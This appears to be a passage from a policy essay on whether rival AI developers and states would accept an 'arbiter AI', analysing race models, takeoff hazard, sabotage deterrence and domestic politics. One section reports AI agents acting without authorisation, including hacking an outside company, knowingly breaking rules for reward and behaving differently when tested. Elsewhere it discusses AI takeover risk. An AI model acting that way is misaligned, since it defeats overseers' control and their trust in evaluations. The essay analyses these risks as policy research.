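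The last stage of the handover is the weakest point because its date is known in advance. In Stafford and Trager's model, by contrast, nobody knows which discovery will be transformative, so nobody can plan to break the bargain just before the end. Under a timetable, a leader that meant to keep its dominance could accept every stage except the final one, and a follower that suspected this would hold back its own concessions earlier. The parties could make the final step smaller by transferring the most important powers first and the trivial ones last, but then they would have to trust the arbiter with the important powers when it was newest and least tested. The arbiter's chance of failure, f, would be highest in the stages that mattered most, and a leader would have to weigh that against the chance that its rival would leave before the end.

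## What does racing cost the party most likely to win?

A leader that distrusts the last stage of a handover can refuse the deal and race. In the running example, racing brings a 20 per cent chance of disaster (d), which the leader would suffer even if it won. Some of the danger would exist at any speed, because nobody yet knows how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Racing adds to it when competitors drop precautions to stay ahead.

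### A rival that can't win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this trade by giving each team a score equal to its capability minus its safety level. Their model resembles that of Emery and colleagues, except that the team with the highest score always wins and builds the first powerful AI. Capability lies between 0 and a maximum, µ. The safety level, between 0 and 1, is the chance that the winner's AI works instead of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1−e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity.

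Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.5. Enmity is 1, so each side considers the other's success as bad as a disaster. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.5. The follower can't beat that even by abandoning every precaution. The leader wins (p = 1), and its AI has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster (d = 0.7). With no rival, it would have chosen complete safety and kept the whole prize, so racing a follower with no chance of winning reduces the prize's expected value by 70 per cent. This leader should accept an arbiter AI with a 10 per cent chance of failure for any share above a third.

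Lower enmity lets the leader take more care and still win. If e is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40 per cent. The follower could overtake only with a safety level below 0.3. It does at least as well by letting the leader win, because it values a safe win by the leader half as much as its own, and half of 0.6 is 0.3.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger for any number of teams, n. When no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With µ set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

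| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A larger µ generally makes the race safer, because skill counts for more and corner-cutting for less. With µ at 2, two teams that have an enmity of 1 and know each other's capabilities face a 42 per cent chance of disaster instead of 67 per cent. Adding teams can also make the race safer, but only when µ is large and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

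Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. An arbiter AI could more directly remove the reason for cutting corners, because a follower that overtook the leader would still get only its agreed share.

### Three companies and a shared danger

In that model only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, whereas *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lets any competitor's AI cause one. It models three evenly matched companies during a "takeoff", the period from when AI automates the engineering side of AI research to when AI outperforms human scientists in every field. Each company uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research, a constant share of its choosing to make its AI more capable, and the rest to serve customers.

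Each month that a powerful system is in use adds danger, and so does training a stronger one. Both dangers shrink as safety knowledge grows over time. A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the value of all of them. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize worth half of their combined value, and finishing takeoff earlier improves a company's chance of winning it. A one-year lead over two equally matched rivals raises that chance from a third to 55 per cent.

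Another month of delay is worthwhile to a company only if it removes enough danger. For a racing company, Gan derives the threshold

Nr + κ(N−1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent), κ is the sensitivity of the contest to a head start (0.075) and π is the prize's share of the companies' combined value (0.5). With three companies this comes to about 8.3 per cent. The month must cut the total hazard, a running sum of danger that is close to a probability when it is small, by 0.083. If one rule bound all three companies, the threshold would be r alone, or 0.25 per cent. The racing threshold is 33 times higher because each company counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, and because each can improve its odds by speeding up, although the three can't all do so at once.

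| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule binds three companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

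The 75 per cent is an assumption that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also sets κ so that three racing companies use half their computing power for capability research. The calculation therefore estimates how much of an assumed danger a common rule could remove, not how dangerous a real race is.

Making every company spend more on safety reduces the chance of catastrophe much less if the companies keep racing. If the safety share rises from 5 to 25 per cent, racing companies put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75.0 to 53.6 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it is 4.1 per cent. Making safety research more productive has a similar effect, because racing faster cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super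 Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race.

Fixing the shares in advance would work better. If speed didn't affect the odds of winning the prize, the three companies would spend 0.33 per cent of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 per cent. That would close 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. An arbiter could achieve this without a speed limit by guaranteeing each company's share no matter when the company finished. But if Gan first makes each company count all the danger its own research adds, the prize accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap, so competition for the prize and the failure to count all the danger reinforce each other.

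Gan's companies start level, but the same figures suggest that even a company certain to win the prize should settle for a share of it. Such a company would have a 25 per cent chance of surviving the race, and if it survived it would hold two-thirds of the companies' combined value. After Gan's discounting for delay, an arbiter that enforced the common rule and had a 10 per cent chance of failing would need to offer it only about 22 per cent of that combined value. If racing instead carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the company should still settle, but it would want about 62 per cent.

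### Where the model breaks down

Gan's results depend on delay making AI safer. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also exposes people to each dangerous system for longer. If time added no safety knowledge, delay would only add exposure, so a racing company would not slow down and a common rule would not require it to.

Exposure also matters more in a short takeoff, when companies face the same danger in fewer months. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three companies settle on spending half their computing power on capability research. In a 9-month takeoff, a company whose rivals chose that share would do better by either nearly stopping or racing at full speed. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075, companies race at full speed in takeoffs of 9 and 12 months, with a 77 to 79 per cent chance of catastrophe.

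The calibration also fails in three other cases:

- Racing at full speed carries less than about a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe. Impatience and neglect of the danger to others are then enough to push companies beyond the assumed speed, even with no prize.
- A 12-month pause would still leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49 per cent.
- More than about 79 per cent of the danger comes from having powerful systems in use, and less than 21 per cent from training stronger ones.

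For a leader, the most restrictive assumption is probably that each company moves at a constant speed. The companies in Gan's model can't slow down when they see that they are well ahead, as real companies could. They also ignore revenue from customers and harm to people outside the industry, and in the model the danger ends when takeoff ends.

### Why the winner may lose

*Against racing to AGI* makes its case without a numerical model of danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant what advocates of racing believe, which is that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who that is, and that other countries are racing or soon will. By AGI they mean AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every cognitive field. Given these beliefs, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races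 and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then change these payoffs one premise at a time.

Racing raises five dangers at once. An AI could take power against its developers' wishes, or a small group could use an obedient AI to seize power. A rival could start a war to prevent its own defeat. Repeated disruption could wear down a society until it collapsed, and competition could lead people to hand control to AI little by little. Making AI do what its developers intend would remove only the first danger, and it could make it easier for a small group to seize power. If each danger had an independent 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent, though the dangers may not be independent.

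Societies also need time and openness to deal with such dangers, so that legislatures can debate laws and governments can negotiate agreements. A race shortens the time available and rewards secrecy.

Racing also hinders technical safety research. Much of this research tests whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping after a bad result. If progress is twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next arrives. Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need the most advanced systems to study and to use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that these systems may help, but expect competitors to use most of their human and AI labour to get further ahead. Because of all these dangers, they lower each side's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race.

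They next question whether the winner would gain dominance. A rival with slightly weaker AI may still be able to defend itself, and rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. Rapid AI self-improvement could create a decisive lead, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the AI. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as the payoff for mutual restraint.

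The last premise is that a rival's choice isn't fixed. Racing encourages the rival to race, but verification, enforcement and joint safety research could persuade it to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which turns the race into a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to hold back if the other does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs treat the two sides as equals, but their conclusion still holds if one is more likely to win. If both race, the payoffs add up to 2, so an 80–20 split would give the leader 1.6. The leader would still get more from racing alone (3), and more again from mutual restraint (5). The weak point is the increase from 3 to 5, which assumes that cooperation can work, although the paper acknowledges that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing it. An arbiter AI is one such proposal,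 so the argument gives a leader a reason to want an arbiter but no evidence that one would work. The paper also takes no position on whether a country should race against a rival that will race regardless.

### How well do leaders control their systems?

Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of a race into three: a rival overtakes the leader, the race causes a war, or people lose control of AI. Speeding up makes it less likely that a rival overtakes the leader, but more likely that the leader loses control of its own systems. Even if the leader beats every rival, its own AI could take the dominant position the leader expected to hold.

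In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed several incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation, including some that hacked an outside company. Rendall and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI, the evaluation group METR and the UK's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, the signal that developers use to train them. They add that advanced systems can often recognise a test and sometimes behave differently during one. A leader therefore can't treat good test results as proof that a system is safe.

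The incidents show that a company can be among the most advanced in the world without fully controlling its AI. We can't estimate from them how likely a catastrophe is. Breaking a rule to score well on a task is far less serious than seizing power, and people detected and investigated these incidents. In a race, though, companies would have less time to investigate, and their systems would be more capable. A leader that had put d at 5 per cent now has reason to choose a higher figure.

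### A small danger, or a careless rival

Many leaders may still think the danger is small. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, and a forecasting group that gives a 25 per cent chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Gan argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these estimates, because they also allow for slower progress. A leader may disagree, and an arbiter AI would not change its mind. In the running example, even with the arbiter, a leader that puts the danger at 5 per cent asks for more than the follower will concede.

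A leader that accepts AI is dangerous may also race because it thinks its rival is careless. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 per cent if the leader wins and 50 per cent if the follower does. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, the leader values racing at 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72 of the prize. It would therefore want at least 80 per cent of the prize from an arbiter with a 10 per cent chance of failing. The follower would accept as little as 11 per cent, so a deal is possible, but the leader's minimum is higher than the 71 per cent in the running example.

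This leader would be right not to slow down alone. In Gan's model, when one of three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. The company that cut back also loses most of its chance at the prize. An arbiter addresses this problem because it holds rivals to the same limits and can enforce those limits.

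An agreement between the leaders doesn't by itself remove the danger from a careless developer outside it. Rendall and colleagues warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most have no realistic chance of overtaking the United States or China today. But Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, so an arbiter that enforced a deal between two countries would also need some power over everyone else.

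### Spending the lead on safety

The most developed reply accepts that AI is dangerous and that rivals are careless. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a lead, then "cash in" part of it by putting more work into safety when AI began to improve itself rapidly. The United States would then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader far enough ahead takes every precaution, which gives this plan some support. But the lead has to be large to reduce the risk much. Gan assumes, as a baseline, that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. The same formula gives about 54 per cent after a pause of seven months, roughly the present American lead over China. Racing to lengthen the lead may also use up time and staff needed for earlier safety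 research.

Rendall and colleagues object that the plan depends on China not attacking before the United States reaches superintelligence, and on Washington then being able to intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or overthrow its government at a tolerable cost. A government that had raced to win would also have to delay its victory for the sake of safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. They add that a US monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator in the United States.

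A leader that spends seven months on safety while its rival keeps going gives up most of its advantage and gains only a safer system. If it signed a deal while still ahead, it could get the same seven months and a larger share in return for its lead. An arbiter is therefore a better use of a lead, provided the leader can trust one in time.

Trusting an arbiter AI may require solving the same problem that makes racing dangerous. If nobody knows how to make a powerful AI follow its developers' intentions, nobody knows how to make a powerful arbiter follow a treaty. The arbiter's chance of failure, f, would then rise with d. The parties could lower f by sharing safety research and taking longer to build the arbiter than rivals would take to build their own systems, but only if extra time makes AI safer. Slowing down helps in Gan's model under the same condition. If extra time doesn't make AI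 safer, f may be about as high as d, which would leave almost nothing to bargain over for parties that value shares in proportion to their size.

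## What can rivals do to make dominance costly?

A leader can bargain with a rival, unlike with a faulty AI. A follower with little hope of winning may still be able to steal the leader's technology, wreck its data centres or start a war before the leader finishes. These threats make racing less valuable to the leader, so they also lower the minimum share it should accept in a deal.

### From theft to missile strikes

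Theft is the follower's least drastic option, because it lets the follower catch up without destroying anything. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that even the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the atomic bomb, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Stronger security has drawbacks. Isolating a project from outside networks and watching its staff closely may drive away talented researchers, and concentrating the work in a few guarded places makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

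Rivals can slow the leader down through sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how this could escalate from hacking, to "poisoning" a model (tampering with it so that it misbehaves), to destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, consider AI projects easy targets. The largest data centres are hard to build underground because they take up so much space and give off so much heat. Most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The American lead is vulnerable to such a blockade because it depends on chips made in Taiwan. Wider economic pressure mostly favours the United States, which controls the dollar and is home to the largest cloud companies.

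The most extreme option is preventive war, an attack to stop a rival's project before it succeeds. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that attackers could target power stations, chip factories, AI researchers or investors, with methods ranging from hacking and assassination to long-range missiles.

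In the running example, suppose that sabotage cuts the leader's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6. As when doubt about its lead lowers that chance, the leader's break-even share falls from 0.71 to 0.53, and the bargaining range shifts without widening. But if the sabotage also raised the chance of disaster from 20 to 30 per cent by risking war, the leader would accept a share as low as 0.47 and the follower would concede up to 0.69. The range would widen from 11 points to 22 because both sides would have more to lose.

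A threat like this is believable because the follower would gain by carrying it out. Racing without sabotage is worth 0.16 to the follower. If sabotage doubles its chance of winning to 0.4, it gains as long as the total chance of disaster stays below 60 per cent. The leader has less to gain from striking first. An attack that raised its chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.95 would benefit it only if the chance of disaster stayed below about 33 per cent. Mueller likewise suggests that a state losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy the leader's, so a leader's threat to retaliate in kind may not deter it.

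However, a follower may have reason not to attack. Mueller thinks China might let the Americans reach AGI first, steal the results and try to put them to use faster. Destroying American laboratories would then destroy what China planned to copy. Katzke and Futerman describe this as a dilemma for the leader, because protecting its work from theft helps stop rivals from keeping pace but gives them more reason to attack.

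### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman direct this argument at people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and ask what rivals would then do.

A decisive advantage would have to come suddenly, because if progress were gradual, rivals would keep up or see defeat coming and intervene. It would also have to overcome rivals' nuclear weapons, since a state that can still retaliate with them isn't at anyone's mercy. A project that promised such an advantage would therefore threaten the survival of every nuclear rival and give those rivals reason to attack before it was finished. They might expect a limited strike, perhaps a cyberattack or conventional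 missiles, not to escalate because the United States would also want to avoid nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which players who had fallen behind regularly went to war.

They allow that a leader might avoid a serious risk of war under any of three conditions, but find a problem with each:

- **The rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do.** In that case they aren't racing to build it, and the main reason for the United States to race disappears.
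- **The leader hides how close it is.** Construction, energy use, supply chains and the activities of researchers would all give clues, so Katzke and Futerman doubt that China would fail to notice.
- **The rivals think they are likely enough to win.** The race would then have to be dangerously close, with almost every resource going into speed, and no lead left over to spend on safety.

The first two conditions are less hopeless together than separately. But a rival might understand superintelligence in general, be unsure how close the leader was, and hesitate until it was too late. The argument also shows only that an attack could be rational, not that it is likely. Mueller observes that states are often hostile to each other but rarely go to war, and that leaders are usually reluctant to take large risks knowingly.

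A high enough risk of war could persuade a leading state not to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. A state concerned only with its own survival would build. But if building also carried an independent chance of ruinous war above about 11 per cent, the combined risk of losing control or war would exceed 20 per cent, and holding back would be safer.

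Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their payoff table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. On these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. The payoff for racing alone is low because of the risks of war, loss of control and whoever commands the AI overthrowing democracy at home. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state should hold back only if it thought its rival more likely than not to do so.

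They therefore think that inspections, backed by the fear of war, could be enough without a separate enforcer. They doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. An arbiter AI with power over both states would be an attempt at such a commitment.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states make the threat of sabotage predictable rather than leave rivals to attack in a panic. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other in return.

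Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on prevention rather than retaliation. If a state bids for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals disable the project, starting with espionage and covert sabotage and striking data centres only if milder steps fail. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, also proposes joint off-switches. It describes the standoff as temporary, with the hope that it will eventually lead to a project that several countries supervise and whose benefits they share. Such a project would be a large step towards an arbiter AI.

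*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that a standoff of this kind may be the default, whether or not anyone plans it. It adds that each side would need to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it, though critics doubt that either condition would be met.

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model with much less infrastructure than its American competitors used, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said its release in January 2025 surprised them. A breakthrough might also happen faster than spies can report it, or in one of many separate laboratories. Spying could also raise tensions, because a state that watches a rival's progress can copy it.

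A state might mistakenly attack a rival that was only building a national cloud service, or do nothing while a rival took an unbeatable lead. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that its adversary's spies detect 90 per cent of real cases but also raise the alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. About two-thirds of their alarms would be false. Arnold warns that each side might also strike first because it expected the other to. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that a faster and more open race could reduce the danger by shortening the period of uncertainty, although it would also leave less time to check an alarm.

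Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted MAIM. They believe agreed inspections and regular talks would reduce mistakes. They answer the objection that a breakthrough might take only days or weeks by saying that most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. Their first point is a good reason to prefer MAIM to a race with no rules, but it doesn't make the alarms more accurate. Inspections would, but they require cooperation that rivals find hard to achieve.

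Others, including Peter Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that sabotage would deter anyone. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that a state could get far enough ahead to dominate, since the United States and China are only months apart. They also argue that states may not be able to identify an attacker or rely on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage needs neither, because the victim loses its project even if it never learns who did it.

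Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its AI project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. This argument is persuasive if rivals threaten every advanced AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja would instead aim the heaviest threats at especially dangerous methods, above all fully automated AI research, so that a state could avoid sabotage by choosing a safer method. They add that a state determined to go on would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down.

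That protection could undermine deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, the only remaining deterrent would be the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid strengthening their defences in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. A leader could also make its projects easier to attack to reassure its rivals, as in Plan A, where each country puts data centres within the other's reach. Mueller thinks this would be hard to arrange in the United States, where many private companies own the data centres and have built in spare capacity.

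### Acceptance, coercion and agreement

A state that learns its rival will soon have a far more powerful AI can accept the AI, try to stop it, or negotiate before the rival deploys it. Great powers have sometimes accepted a loss of position peacefully. Britain gave way to the United States as the leading power in the twentieth century, and the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep it from getting the atomic bomb. Acceptance avoids war, but it leaves the weaker state dependent on its rival's goodwill.

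Coercion often begins with milder measures and escalates when they fail. The United States and its allies imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. The United States and Israel used Stuxnet, a computer worm, to destroy many Iranian centrifuges, and in 2025 they bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Sanctions and sabotage may only delay a determined state, and if AI progress were fast, rivals would have less time for each step.

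An agreement would set out when a state may deploy its AI, which safety tests the AI must pass and which uses are banned. Rivals could, for example, install a two-key lock, so that neither could start a very large computation without the other's approval. They would still have to trust each other to keep the lock in place, but an arbiter AI could maintain it for them.

The running example shows why a leader might still resist. Coercion here means sabotage that cuts the leader's chance of winning to 60 per cent and raises the danger to 30 per cent. Agreement means a 60–40 split under an arbiter with a 10 per cent chance of failure.

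| Follower's response | Value to the leader | Value to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Coercion | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Agreement | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The leader does best if the follower accepts defeat, so it should sign on these terms only if it thinks the chance that the follower would otherwise turn to coercion is above about 45 per cent. A leader that thinks its rival is bluffing will refuse. The follower can improve its chances of a deal by asking for less. The 75–25 split from the original example would suit the leader even if it expected no attack.

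### A reason for an arbiter, or a substitute for one

The threat of sabotage can make an arbiter attractive by lowering the value of racing and showing both sides how dangerous a race would be. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a natural route to cooperation. In their view, states wouldn't agree to halt development unless they could detect violations and stop them. Once they could carry out inspections and disable a forbidden project, they could transfer those powers to an arbiter. Neither side would then have to judge, under pressure, whether to bomb the other's data centres.

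But if deterrence works well, a leader may see no need for an arbiter, since it would keep control of its own forces and could leave the standoff later. Suppose a breakdown of the standoff would start the race, with its 20 per cent chance of disaster. The standoff would then be as dangerous as an arbiter with a 10 per cent chance of failure once the cumulative chance of a breakdown reached 50 per cent. That would take about 23 years if the chance were 3 per cent a year, and less than seven if it were 10 per cent. This comparison leaves out the benefits of advanced AI that both sides would give up while they waited.

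How long a standoff could last depends on how easily rivals can inspect each other. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI look alike, and inspections close enough to tell them apart could expose industrial and military secrets. Katzke and Futerman apply Vaynman and Volpe's earlier research to superintelligence and are more hopeful, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres and would stand out from ordinary AI. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to train such a system with less computing power or across many sites. Rivals could then rely less on watching data centres to maintain a standoff, and the case for an arbiter would be stronger.

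### When the leader can no longer be hurt

A leader might eventually protect its data centres, shut out spies and build defences that no rival could overcome. Suppose its chance of winning rises to 1 and the chance of disaster falls from 20 to 8 per cent because war is no longer a threat. Racing is then worth 0.92 of the prize to the leader. An arbiter with a 10 per cent chance of failure would be worth only 0.9, even if it gave the leader the entire prize, so no share would be enough. The follower therefore has the most leverage before the leader's defences are complete, and if it sees that leverage disappearing, it has a reason to attack while it still can. A leader that wants a peaceful deal should leave itself open to attack until the arbiter is running.

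Fearon, whose bargaining model underlies the running example, doubts that a leader could ever become this secure against a nuclear power. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would need thousands of steps to work together, and the whole operation could not be tested beforehand. The target could also hide submarines and mobile launchers among decoys. A state facing excellent missile defences could smuggle bombs into the leader's territory instead. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, but he considers that fanciful.

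Winning the AI race might not mean winning everything if the loser has nuclear weapons. If those weapons guaranteed the loser a fifth of the prize, even a leader certain to win could expect only 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, from a race with a 20 per cent chance of disaster. Its break-even share would be 0.71, as in the original example. But nuclear threats probably can't secure a fifth of the world's new wealth. Fearon compares a nuclear crisis to an auction won by the side willing to run the greater risk. A government would risk nuclear war to survive, but few would believe that it would do so for a larger share of the profits from AI. If its weapons secured only 2 per cent of the prize, the leader's break-even share would be 0.87.

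Mueller cautions that leaders will act on what they believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. A leader that wrongly thought itself safe would refuse terms it ought to accept. A rival that also believed the leader would be safe might attack before the defence was ready.

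## Do company heads and governments have the same reasons to consent?

The head of the leading AI company and the president of the leading country could respond differently to the offer of an arbiter AI even if they agreed on every probability. A company has to deal with investors, staff and competition law, and its own government may seize its technology. A government has no authority above it, but it can lose an election, a war or its hold on power.

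### What a company can agree to

In the running example, a company with an 80 per cent chance of winning needs at least 0.71 of the prize to accept an arbiter. Some of its investors would accept less. A pension fund that owns a tenth of the leader and a tenth of the follower earns the same whichever wins, so it cares only whether the prize survives. The prize has an 80 per cent chance of surviving a race and a 90 per cent chance under the arbiter, so the fund prefers the arbiter however the companies divide the prize. A founder whose whole fortune is in the leader still needs at least 0.71. Whether a company consents therefore depends partly on which shareholders control the votes.

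Competition law is a further obstacle. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to divide a market or limit output, even for a good cause. An arbiter that guaranteed each company's share could count as dividing the market, and one that capped the speed of development could count as limiting output. Two American companies would probably need an exemption from Congress before they signed.

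Staff can also block a deal. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. An arbiter could control a company's chips and models, but its researchers could still take what they know to a developer outside the agreement. Researchers who fear the AI race could also threaten to leave unless their employer agrees to a deal.

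The government's power over a company changes the calculation more than any of these. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the government takes over the winning company's AI and leaves the company nothing. Racing is then worth 0.48 to the company instead of 0.64. The break-even share would stay at 0.71 if the government were equally likely to take the company's share under the arbiter, but would fall to 0.53 if the government guaranteed the agreement. An arbiter therefore protects a company from its own government only if that government accepts the arbiter.

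The law limits such seizures. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. But Congress could authorise a seizure, and governments are unlikely to tolerate a private arbiter that could enforce a deal against them. Companies could build an arbiter, but they would need government support for it.

### What a state has to protect

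States worry most about security, and American officials define that as staying ahead. In The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, describes the American aim as "strategic stability" but insists on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. An arbiter that guaranteed the United States the larger share might meet that aim, but an equal split would not.

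Military uses of AI make consent harder, because an arbiter would need some power over the forces that each side is using AI to improve. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that in September 2026 US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

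Elections limit how long an American president can speak for the country. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research argues in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that President Trump is now less able to deliver what he promised. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

China's leaders don't face that test, but they have to protect the Communist Party's control. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its own security and AI a way to manage society. Foreign inspectors and an AI that no official could overrule would threaten both. But an arbiter that refused to take part in a coup, like the AIs in Plan A's final handover, might still appeal to whoever held office.

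### Rivals inside the leading side

The last point applies to democracies too. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that a president can't easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator because they are of little use in a struggle at home. He says superintelligence would be useful in any struggle. Kokotajlo concludes that many Americans should want a deal with China to protect themselves from whoever would control the winning AI.

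In the running example, suppose the governing party has an even chance of still being in office when the race ends, and expects its opponents to use dominance against it if they hold office by then. Racing is then worth 0.32 to the party instead of 0.64. If an arbiter would protect the party's share whoever governed, the party should accept as little as 0.36. People who expect to command the winning AI themselves don't have this reason to settle, and they may be the ones making the decision.

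However, the arbiter would have to enforce rules inside the United States to protect Americans from one another, and China would share control of it. Americans who distrust the other party may distrust Beijing more. They could instead divide control of the country's most powerful AI among Congress, the courts and the president. That would give them some of the same protection without a foreign partner, which would weaken this argument for an international arbiter.

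Splits can also keep a leader from negotiating at all. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department was slow to restrict exports of certain Nvidia chips to China. Guo says the Chinese see an internal fight and "don't really know who they can talk to". Bessent later played down the disagreement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

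### Why both governments sign in Plan A

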